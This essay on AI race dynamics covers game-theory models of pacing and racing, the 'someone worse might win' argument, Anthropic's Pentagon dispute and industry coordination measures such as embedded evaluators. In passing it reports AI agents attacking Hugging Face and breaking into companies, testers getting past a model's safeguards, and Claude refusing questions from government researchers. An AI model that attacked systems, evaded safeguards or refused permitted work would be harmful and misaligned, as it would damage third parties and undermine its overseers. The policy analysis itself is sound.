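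With g = 0.5, α = 0.30 and β = 0.20, profits grow by 10% a year in a race and 5% under pacing. Joint pacing pays more once the hazard exceeds 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster a year. But that doesn't guarantee that either firm will slow down. Suppose the hazard is 0.10, future profits are discounted at 15% a year, and each firm has to choose one speed and keep it forever. The model's formulas give these values, in multiples of a firm's current annual profit:

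| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3.3, B gets 20 |
| **A races** | A gets 20, B gets 3.3 | A gets 6.7, B gets 6.7 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, and both firms would race.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can escape it because they see each other's progress and respond. If A starts to race, B immediately races too, so A gets 6.7 instead of 20 and would have done better to keep pacing. Pacing is now an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone. But racing is still an equilibrium too, because if A expects B to race whatever happens, A's best response is to race.

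Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the leading firm would slow down even if its rival never did. If a leader at the threshold slows down for a year, it loses half a year's progress, which costs it about 15% of its later profits (0.5 × 0.30). In return, it avoids a year of danger, provided its rival doesn't overtake it. Slowing down is worthwhile if the hazard is above 0.15, or more generally above (1 − g)α.

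| Annual hazard above the threshold | Equilibrium | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Only racing | At 0.03, joint racing is worth 12.5 and joint pacing 10 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing | At 0.10, racing is worth 6.7 and pacing 10 |
| Above 0.15 | Only pacing | At 0.20, racing is worth 4 and pacing 10 |

Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries because firms give up less growth by pacing. If g rises to 0.8, the boundaries fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and a hazard of 0.10 is enough to rule out the racing equilibrium. Patience also favors pacing if the hazard increases as firms move further above the threshold, since patient firms care more about the dangerous later years. If rivalry becomes fiercer and β rises to 0.28, the lower boundary falls to 0.01 because firms gain very little by racing together. The upper boundary stays at 0.15, so they could still get stuck in a race.

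The boundaries are much higher if profits depend more strongly on capability. Fudenberg and Koh's own illustrations use α = 2 and β = 1, which would put the boundaries at 0.5 and 1 when g is 0.5. If time is measured in years, pacing becomes possible only when racing carries a 39% chance of disaster within a year, and certain only when that chance reaches 63%. A company that expects enormous profits from its next few models could therefore find it rational to race at risks that almost anyone else would reject.

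Firms can also wait too long to pause. In the example with a hazard of 0.10, two firms that have raced level with each other for more than about three and a quarter years would both rather keep racing. Safety would catch up only after a pause as long as the race so far, and the firms would be in danger throughout the pause because their existing systems would still be above the threshold.

The most profitable form of cooperation is not always the safest. When the discount rate and the hazard add up to less than α, as they do in this example, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing quickly. Both firms earn more than they would from steady pacing, but the fast development puts both at risk.

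### Does it help if rivals can see each other's progress?

Companies usually have internal models that are more capable than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm that promised to pace can race in secret during the delay and gain a lasting lead before its rival responds. In the example, pacing can survive a delay of nearly six years if the hazard is 0.10, but only one year if it is 0.06 and six months if it is 0.055. If the hazard is above 0.15, pacing can survive any delay.

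An embedded evaluator could shorten the delay by reporting on internal AI systems. But this version of the model assumes that systems become dangerous only once deployed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI never intended to release, so outsiders have reason to want early information even when it doesn't affect pacing.

Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that in their model knowing more about capabilities makes disaster more likely. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. Each team in the model chooses only once, so a rival can't punish a leader for cutting its precautions or reward it for holding back.

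In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms use what they see to check whether a rival is still pacing. An evaluator might be able to confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed speed without revealing how good its best model was. That would help rivals trust each other without telling them how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

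Information about capabilities can make a race safer even when each competitor chooses only once. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model by letting a weaker competitor win through luck. Competitors relax if they learn they are far apart but cut safety sharply if they learn they are close. Overall, public information is safer than private information unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter more when a new technology is a version of an existing one. Successive AI models may fit that description, so publishing capabilities could still be dangerous.

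*Racing to Ruin* models firms that can't start again once they stop, and each would like its rival to stop first. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Learning much faster helps, but a small improvement can make things worse when the firms only partly trust each other. Each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop, so neither wants to stop first.

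For now, developers release models often enough to respond to each other, which strengthens the case for transparency. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once. If recursive self-improvement gave one company a decisive lead within weeks, its rivals could discover a broken promise too late to respond.

### What the model leaves out

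In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises by itself, so firms don't have to devote resources to safety. If safety research took computing power away from products, each firm would be tempted to leave it to the other, and the threshold would rise more slowly. In Gan's model, developers do have to devote resources to safety research, but the share they devote stays the same throughout the takeoff. They therefore can't threaten to speed up if a rival does, which partly explains why restraint is so fragile there.

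With more than two firms, pacing would also require every firm that could take the lead to expect the others to hold back, because a single firm that raced ahead would put them all in danger.

The calculation includes the firms' lost profits but not the harm to anyone else. At a hazard of 0.03, both firms would choose to race, even though ten years above the threshold would carry a 26% chance of disaster. The public might want them to slow down even if the risk were a small fraction of that. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to slow down if they had to bear some of society's losses, which is the aim of liability law.

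### If one competitor thinks the risk is small

The model also assumes that both firms agree about the danger, but real companies don't. Kelly (2026), in *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*, describes technology leaders at an impasse over responsible development.

Suppose A thinks the hazard is 0.10 and B thinks it is 0.02. By B's estimate, joint racing is worth 14.3 and joint pacing only 10. B will race, and A can't deter it by threatening to race too, because B prefers joint racing to joint pacing. A then expects 6.7 from racing and 3.3 from pacing alone, so it races, even though it believes both firms will get a third less than they would from joint pacing.

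If A thought the hazard was 0.20, it would slow down while it was ahead. But once B overtook it, the danger would depend on B's capability and A could no longer make anyone safer by slowing down, so the firm that worries least has the most influence over the risk.

Suspicion can do the same damage as a real disagreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. If both think this is likely enough, they will race until disaster strikes, even if both would prefer to stop. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that cautious companies become less willing to show restraint because they expect companies that underestimate risk to take advantage of it.

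Better evidence about the danger could bring the two estimates together. If tests or incidents persuaded B that the hazard was 0.10, it would have its own reason to pace, although each firm would still need to believe that the other had changed its mind. But the evidence might show that B was right and the hazard was 0.02. Pacing would then cost both firms money, and the case for it would depend on the harm to everyone else. A common rule could make B slow down without persuading it, but B would have a strong reason to oppose a rule that, by its own estimate, would cost it 30% of its value.

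## Is it morally consistent to race because someone worse might win?

A developer that fears a catastrophe may still race because it would rather win than leave the lead to someone it trusts less. The argument goes like this:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever we do.
2. It matters greatly who builds it first.
3. We would build it better than our rivals.
4. So we should try to lead.

Anthropic openly relies on the argument that someone worse might win. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character the company wants its models to have, calls building a technology the company considers dangerous "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, that "if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast."

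The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, makes a similar argument. In a January memorandum (Department of War, 2026), its secretary, Pete Hegseth, describes military AI as a race and tells staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release.

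"Better" means different things in these two versions. Anthropic claims it would be more careful than its rivals, while in Hegseth's version the winner would be better because it would be American. He doesn't claim to be more careful than an adversary, and he asks his staff to take more risk.

Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if trying to lead creates no more danger than a better winner would remove. The actor must also have no better use for its money and influence, such as working for a rule that slows everyone in the race.

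### Is powerful AI coming anyway?

In January, Amodei argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that someone was probably bound to build it once the transistor existed. He thought that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. He called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". In September, he wrote that "we must slow the pace", and that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

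The two essays conflict less than those quotations suggest. In January he already wanted to deny chips to authoritarian states so that democracies could use part of their lead to be more cautious. But by September, after seeing AI speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, he was asking governments to attempt, as far as possible, a kind of coordination he had thought hopeless eight months earlier. The recipe for AI hadn't changed, but the first premise is also partly a guess about what companies and governments would agree to, and events as alarming as that summer's can change that.

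Even if someone will eventually build powerful AI, the date is not fixed, and the fact that it will happen is no reason to hurry. A seven-year delay, for example, would give safety researchers seven more years to work.

In the January essay, Amodei also calls the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling". The belief that the race is unstoppable can also be self-fulfilling. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that could have settled on a measured pace race instead if each expects the other to race regardless. The head of a leading developer encourages that expectation when he says nobody will stop. He can fairly reply that competition wouldn't disappear if he kept quiet. If he wants cooperation, he can still limit the damage by saying on what terms he would stop, as Amodei did that month when he agreed with Demis Hassabis about a pause that included everyone.

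### Does it matter who wins?

Whether racing is consistent depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. If a government might use AI to dominate people, it matters a great deal which government has it. But the winner's nationality offers no protection if AI might escape human control, because then only the winner's precautions matter. Amodei fears both dangers, and he admits that taking time over safety is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian states.

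Amodei's worst case is a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. Dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. He thinks that autonomous weapons, AI surveillance and personalised propaganda would remove this limit, and that a state whose AI designed its own successors might become impossible to catch up with.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own people. Whether a state threatens others depends on whether it is aggressive, and a democracy can be aggressive too. This is a good objection to treating every autocracy as a would-be conqueror, but it doesn't fully answer Amodei, who also worries that several powers could hold each other in check while each repressed its own population.

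But an American lead wouldn't by itself free anyone in China. Amodei's argument also depends on the claim that a coalition of democracies with dominant AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. The coalition would need a large and lasting lead, which nuclear weapons and rivals that catch up quickly make hard to get and use.

### Does a careful competitor replace a careless one?

Suppose that whichever existing developer wins, there is a 30% chance of catastrophe. A more careful newcomer would bring that down to 20% if it won, and it has a one in three chance of winning. The overall risk falls to 26.7%, an improvement of 3.3 percentage points. But the newcomer also gives everyone else another rival to outrun. If that raises the risk by more than 3.3 points whoever wins, the careful company has made the world more dangerous by joining. In general, joining helps only if

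q × d > a,

where q is the newcomer's chance of winning, d is how much safer its victory would be, and a is the danger its presence adds.

Nobody knows the value of a, and theorists disagree even about whether it is positive. In Gan's main example, going from two developers to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, so a is 22 points. To offset that, a newcomer with a one in three chance of winning would have to be 66 points safer than its rivals, which means its own risk could be only 9%. This comparison is rough, because in Gan's model any developer can cause the catastrophe, not just the winner. In Polborn's model, a third competitor makes the race safer, so a newcomer would help even if it were no more careful than the rest.

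The value of d isn't fixed either. A developer that lowers its standards when rivals do provides less benefit in a close race, when its care would matter most. Anthropic's revised safety policy no longer promises a pause when a close rival is careless, which weakens the case for having Anthropic in the race.

Anthropic's Constitution gives a reason to compete that doesn't depend on winning. It says that commercial success lets the company study frontier models and influence policy and industry norms. A company that always came second could still reduce the danger this way if its rivals copied its precautions. Whether it would reduce the danger enough to justify racing depends on the evidence, including whether its engineers and computing power would otherwise have gone to less careful developers or would not have gone into frontier AI at all. The company takes resources away from worse developers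 only in the first case.

### Can every competitor think itself the better one?

If five developers each believe they are the most careful, at least four are mistaken. A developer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that it is the most careful, because it would probably be just as confident if it were one of the four. Its staff may also own shares that rise in value if they conclude that they should keep racing.

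States have the same problem. A Chinese official who expects the United States to use a lead in AI to subjugate China can follow all four steps of the argument and conclude that China must win. An American who rejects this conclusion has to find a false premise in the argument, and the official can answer the claim that America is better by making the same claim about China.

One solution is to restate the third premise, without naming anyone, as the principle that the developer with the best record on some public measure should lead. Anyone who adopts this principle has to accept that a rival with a better record should lead instead. OpenAI came close to this in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came near to building AGI first. This promise set a real condition for giving up the race, although OpenAI kept the right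 to decide which rivals qualified.

Amodei makes a different concession, that AI companies might use AI to seize power. He lists them fourth, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies, and undemocratic countries with large data centres, and admits that this is awkward for him to say as the head of an AI company. He wants outsiders to watch AI companies closely. This makes his version of the third premise more credible than one based on trust, but only to the extent that outsiders can see what Anthropic does.

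### Does "someone else would do it" excuse anything?

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a very similar case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist with young children, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a keener chemist who will push the work along faster. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, would tell George to accept. Williams doubted this was right. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do after we refuse.

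One reply is that the people these weapons might kill have more at stake than George does. If he could slow the work by taking the job, refusing it would protect his conscience at greater risk to them.

But George would be filling a vacancy, so by accepting the job he keeps out someone worse. An engineer who joins an AI company may be in the same position. The founders of a new company create new posts while the rival's laboratory keeps running, so they need separate evidence that they displace another developer or improve its conduct.

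In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so each shooter can say that he would have died anyway. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. By the same reasoning, three AI developers aren't all innocent just because any one of them would have created the danger without the other two. A developer may still be justified if its participation reduces the danger, but it can't use that defence while also claiming that its participation makes no difference.

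Complicity, or shared responsibility for someone else's wrong, extends further within a company than between companies. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the firebombing of Dresden, where so many aircraft took part that no single crew's bombs mattered much. He argues that people are accountable for what they intentionally do together, regardless of how much difference each one makes. On this view, an engineer who only makes training cheaper shares responsibility for the model her team is building. Rival developers have no common project, so one isn't complicit in another's recklessness merely by competing with it. It comes closer to complicity if it sells to the rival or copies its shortcuts.

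Other people's bad behavior can still change what someone owes. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that a person who kept every promise where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others". He concluded that we must always want moral rules to take effect, but must act on them only when we have enough security that others will too. This is probably the best excuse a racing developer has, but it holds only if the developer wants a common rule and obeys it once others are bound by it. A developer that says it can't slow down alone, then lobbies against a rule for everyone, can't use this excuse.

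Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), argues that people needn't do more good than they would have to if everyone did their share. Applied to the race, this would mean that a developer needn't ruin itself through restraint, but would still have to accept about the same loss from delay as it would under a common rule. In Gan's model that loss is 0.25% for each month of delay, far less than the company would lose by giving up the contest. But Murphy was writing about the duty to help people, and a developer that rushes is putting people in danger. Duties not to endanger others, such as the duty not to drive drunk, don't usually weaken when others break them.

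The last defence is that racing may be justified even though it involves some wrongdoing. In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), Michael Walzer describes a decent candidate who can win an election only by promising public contracts to a dishonest local boss. Walzer thinks the candidate may be right to make the deal and still be guilty of something, and that a good politician would know it. Anthropic writes about itself in a similar way, saying that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that it takes "full responsibility" for its actions in the world as it is. It also apologises to Claude for any unnecessary costs it is imposing, in case Claude can be wronged.

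This is more honest than claiming that competition leaves no choice. But Walzer saw that usually nobody punishes politicians with dirty hands, so their guilt can become comfortable. A company that grows rich by doing what it says it would rather not do should expect people to ask what it has given up out of a sense of responsibility. Accepting legal liability for harm would be one convincing answer. A frontier developer also helps create the pressure it complains of, whereas Walzer's candidate didn't make the boss dishonest.

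### Leaving and staying

Critics of Anthropic mostly accept that it means well but reject its bet that racing is better than letting someone worse win. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi wrote that Amodei's January essay had mildly improved his opinion of the company, but that Amodei "essentially affirms his commitment to racing" by ruling out most restraint, arguing that others will go ahead regardless. Zvi broadly sided with Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong.

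Zvi objects that Amodei describes some of the people most worried about AI as "quasi-religious", which Zvi thinks makes it harder for anyone to propose strong measures. He also recalls that Anthropic cited its preference for narrow, "surgical" regulation when arguing against SB 1047, a California safety bill that Zvi considered surgical already. The second complaint is more damaging to moral consistency, because a developer that excuses its racing by saying no common rule exists needs a very good reason to resist one. In his September essay, Amodei partly answers the critics by calling for limits on the whole industry's speed.

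Employees who stay at AI companies say they can do more from inside. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for a slower race while working for the companies running it, and their warning carried weight because they knew the work. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, which is also in the race.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described problems with both leaving an organisation and staying to change it. The people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which deprives it of its best critics. Yet the more harm an organisation could do, the easier it is for its members to believe that they must stay and moderate it. Hirschman's example was the officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in the Johnson administration, where their superiors came to treat them as tame, predictable dissenters.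 Someone who stays at an AI company to influence it can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them leave and telling a friend outside the company.

### Whose values would a winner spread?

When American politicians say that the United States must win so that its values prevail, they usually don't explain how winning would achieve this. Drexel (2026) distinguishes three accounts of how it would in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*.

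On the first account, the country that wins the technical race spreads its values. Britain's industrial lead carried its law, language and institutions around the world, and a decisive lead in AI might do the same for America or China. Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, doubts that either country will get such a lead, because Chinese models trail American ones by only months. He adds that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years. The history of the internet also counts against this account. American engineers designed it to be open and hard to control, but China turned it into a tool for censorship and surveillance, with help from American companies.

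On the second account, a country spreads its values through the AI systems it exports. China takes this seriously enough to require by regulation that frontier AI "uphold core socialist values", and its cheap models and surveillance-equipped "smart cities" are spreading in poorer countries. Drexel thinks the United States has no comparable vision of what democratic AI should be for, and that some American products, such as tools for political manipulation, may weaken democracy.

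It also isn't obvious which values an American system would carry. Drexel gives Anthropic's constitutional approach as the clearest American attempt and says it is meant to evoke the US Constitution. But Anthropic's constitution is mostly about honesty, judgment and human oversight of AI, and a small group at the company wrote most of it. In a memorandum, Hegseth orders the defence department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and to use "objectively truthful" ones. If America won, the values its AI spread might depend on which Americans made the final decisions about it.

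On the third account, rival powers shape a technology's moral future through the rules they work out together. The United States and the Soviet Union gradually agreed to test bans, inspections and a non-proliferation treaty while they were still enemies, and Drexel thinks this diplomacy contributed more to America's eventual success than nuclear superiority did. He expects AI rules to be controversial and incomplete, but he also expects whoever writes workable ones to gain influence. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because leaders can shape the rules. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* replies that if the risks are as large as Amodei says, a single coalition can't govern them, and the states most exposed need to help set the standards.

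Only the first account gives a strong reason to race. If values spread through products, then price, distribution and a clear idea of what the products should do may matter more than a few months' lead. If values spread through diplomacy, a country needs enough capability for others to take it seriously, and they must also trust it to keep its word.

### When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits

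A developer that wants democracies to lead will probably sell to their armed forces. Anthropic did, and Amodei proposed that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic accordingly ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

In a January memorandum, Hegseth called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. This made a clash with Anthropic likely, though the policy covered all suppliers and predated the public quarrel. In February he set Anthropic a deadline. According to TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request*, he threatened both to label the company a supply chain risk and to use the Defense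 Production Act to force it to comply. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as too dangerous to use and the second treats it as essential.

Amodei refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (27 February 2026) gives a separate reason for each limit: current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights.

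The first of these limits is provisional. In an earlier statement, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, the company said it had offered to help the department make such weapons more reliable. The second is a moral limit, but an oddly narrow one, because it protects only Americans. If mass surveillance violates fundamental rights, foreigners presumably have those rights too. Anthropic could defend the difference by arguing that a government that spies on its own voters can escape their control. That is a sound reason, though it concerns protecting democracy rather than a right that everyone has.

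The case for the Pentagon's side is that Americans can vote out a government but not the head of Anthropic, that Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and that a commander can't have software that refuses in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied in March that operational decisions belong to the military and that its own limits concerned only two broad areas of use. Amodei had explained in January why he didn't think legality was enough. The law dates from a time when nobody could have listened to every conversation in public places. He wrote that it would probably be constitutional for the government to record them all, and that AI could turn the recordings into a picture of each citizen's loyalties.

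The department carried out its threat in March under two different laws, and Anthropic sued over both. Two courts then reached opposite results on the same facts:

| | California district court, 27 August | Washington, D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose conduct can count as a supply chain risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Hostile intent** | Required | Not required |
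| **Why the department acted** | To retaliate for Anthropic's public statements | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Result** | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, by two judges to one |

The California judge called the designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The appeals court based its ruling on two incidents: Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible department operation would violate its terms of use (Steptoe, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*). The court found it reasonable for the department to fear that an uncooperative model could lead to deaths, but it did not find that Anthropic had meant any harm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's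 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. By mid-November the company had challenged the ruling, but the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its contracts.

Rivals' actions are less clear. OpenAI said its own Pentagon deal kept the same core limits, but Anthropic remarked that even OpenAI later called the deal's announcement confusing. If the limits were the same, the department punished Anthropic for terms it accepted from OpenAI, and the dispute was about something else. If OpenAI's limits were weaker, Anthropic's refusal sent the work to a less restrictive supplier. Either way, the Pentagon still had a frontier model, much as George's laboratory would still have had a chemist.

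This comparison leaves out some of what the refusal achieved. It made the government defend its demand in court, and it showed that a developer would give up a great deal to keep a promise. But other developers have also seen the consequences. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) points out that the government may now be able to use a law associated with hostile suppliers against any American company whose restrictions get in its way. A developer with less money or weaker convictions might agree to the government's demand rather than risk this.

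Anthropic kept its ethical limits in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause. It lost a powerful customer over the limits, but by pausing it could have lost its place in the race, which by its own argument is the reason it exists.

The dispute also shows that the "we" in "we would build it better" is divided. Anthropic and the Pentagon both want the United States to lead in AI and say this is for the sake of American values. But they could not agree on whether those values allow the government to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or on who should decide.

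## What can developers agree among themselves?

A developer that says it races because no common rule exists could try to write one with its rivals. In 2026 the heads of several American developers said they wanted shared limits, and two companies slowed some of their work, each acting alone. By early December, no two of these companies had announced an agreement that limited how fast either could develop AI.

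### From a petition to a delay

In July the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they disagreed about whether anyone should, so their signatures show wide support for developing the tools but not for using them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes some of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of the start-up Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the tools themselves, before the government got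 involved. But Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that, to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

Business Standard reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and that some signatories feared the eventual rules would favour a few large companies. In the same month Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry standards body.

On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for voluntary slowdowns until developers had shared safety standards. Six days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which has three steps:

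1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its systems and practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei said the second would need government support, because some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult. He still wanted companies to start work on voluntary standards while legislators debated. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that this would go better with "the verifiability provided by permanent embedded evaluators".

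Sam Altman called embedded evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. ABC News reported that he also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but did not say what xAI would do. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

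The main news in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, was the delay to Anthropic's next model and the transfer of staff to safety work. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers won't use the model to make the next generation more capable, but they may use it for security and safety research once they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). The wait gives people time to study a model before it is used to build its successor. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei wants the law to require.

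A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)).

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
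|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | In place since October |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Promised in September, with partial access so far |
| Anthropic's training delay | Under way until at least January |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | On trial |
| A common limit on capability | Proposed, without a number or a date |
| An industry standards body | Proposed |
| A joint agreement to slow down | None announced |

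### What each arrangement asks of a developer

Most of these ideas are older than 2026, and they differ a good deal in what they would demand.

| Arrangement | What a developer commits to | What triggers it | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching safety frameworks | Safeguards as good as its rivals' | A model reaches a stated capability | Mostly the developer | Bad publicity |
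| Shared incident reports | Telling rivals about serious failures | An incident | Usually nobody | Bad publicity, if someone finds out |
| Embedded evaluators | Continuing access for outsiders | Nothing; access is permanent | The evaluators | A critical public report |
| Review by a rival | Access to a model before release | A planned release | The rival's safety staff | A public objection |
| Standards body | Inspection against common rules | A regular schedule | Inspectors who work for all members | A poor grade or expulsion |
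| OpenAI's charter clause | Helping a careful rival instead of competing | The rival is close to AGI | OpenAI | Nothing stated |
| Conditional pledge | A limit, if the others accept it too | The last signature | Evaluators at every company | The others stop complying |

Safety frameworks have spread without any agreement between developers. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published one within eight months. Amodei thinks recruitment helps good practices spread. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects some applicants praise a practice because they want the job, which would mislead other companies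 about how much it matters to recruits.

Incident reports take little effort, and developers can use them to fix the same flaw before it hurts anyone else. But the company that has the incident decides whether to report it. Google disclosed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, and KTVU notes that the disclosure followed an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Prothom Alo relays a Reuters report that OpenAI staff kept quiet about another incident, in which agents turned a German website into a message board. A reporting agreement would need a deadline, such as three days, and someone inside each company who could tell whether the company had missed it.

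Developers have also let governments test their models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. When the institute and its British counterpart ran their first joint evaluation, testers got past the safeguards of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and obtained answers the model should have refused, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Both sides kept the agreement, but it gave the institutes no power to stop a release.

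Review by a rival has a partial precedent. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic's testers found some OpenAI models too willing to help with dangerous requests, and OpenAI's testers found that Claude often refused to answer factual questions when it was unsure. But these models were already on sale, so the tests couldn't delay a release. In a review before release, the reviewer would learn how strong its competitor's next product was and could gain by exaggerating its faults. Companies could reduce both problems by choosing reviewers who do no product work and requiring them to publish the evidence for any objection.

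The best model for a standards body may be the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American electricity companies founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams include engineers from other companies' plants. They grade each plant in private, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributes part of its success to the backing of the government regulator, which could shut a plant down. Unlike AI developers, most of the electricity companies had local monopolies, so a company that closed a reactor for repairs didn't lose customers to the companies whose engineers had inspected it.

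OpenAI's charter makes the most generous promise, to help a careful rival that is close to AGI. It suggests that the promise might apply when the rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI would work out how to help case by case. OpenAI has never announced that any rival qualifies. The promise would restrain OpenAI only if someone else decided whether a rival qualifies and OpenAI said in advance what it would hand over, such as computing power or researchers.

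### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluation has gone furthest. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what was removed.

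METR has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access, and other evaluators have less. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on those terms. At the middle level, evaluators receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions.

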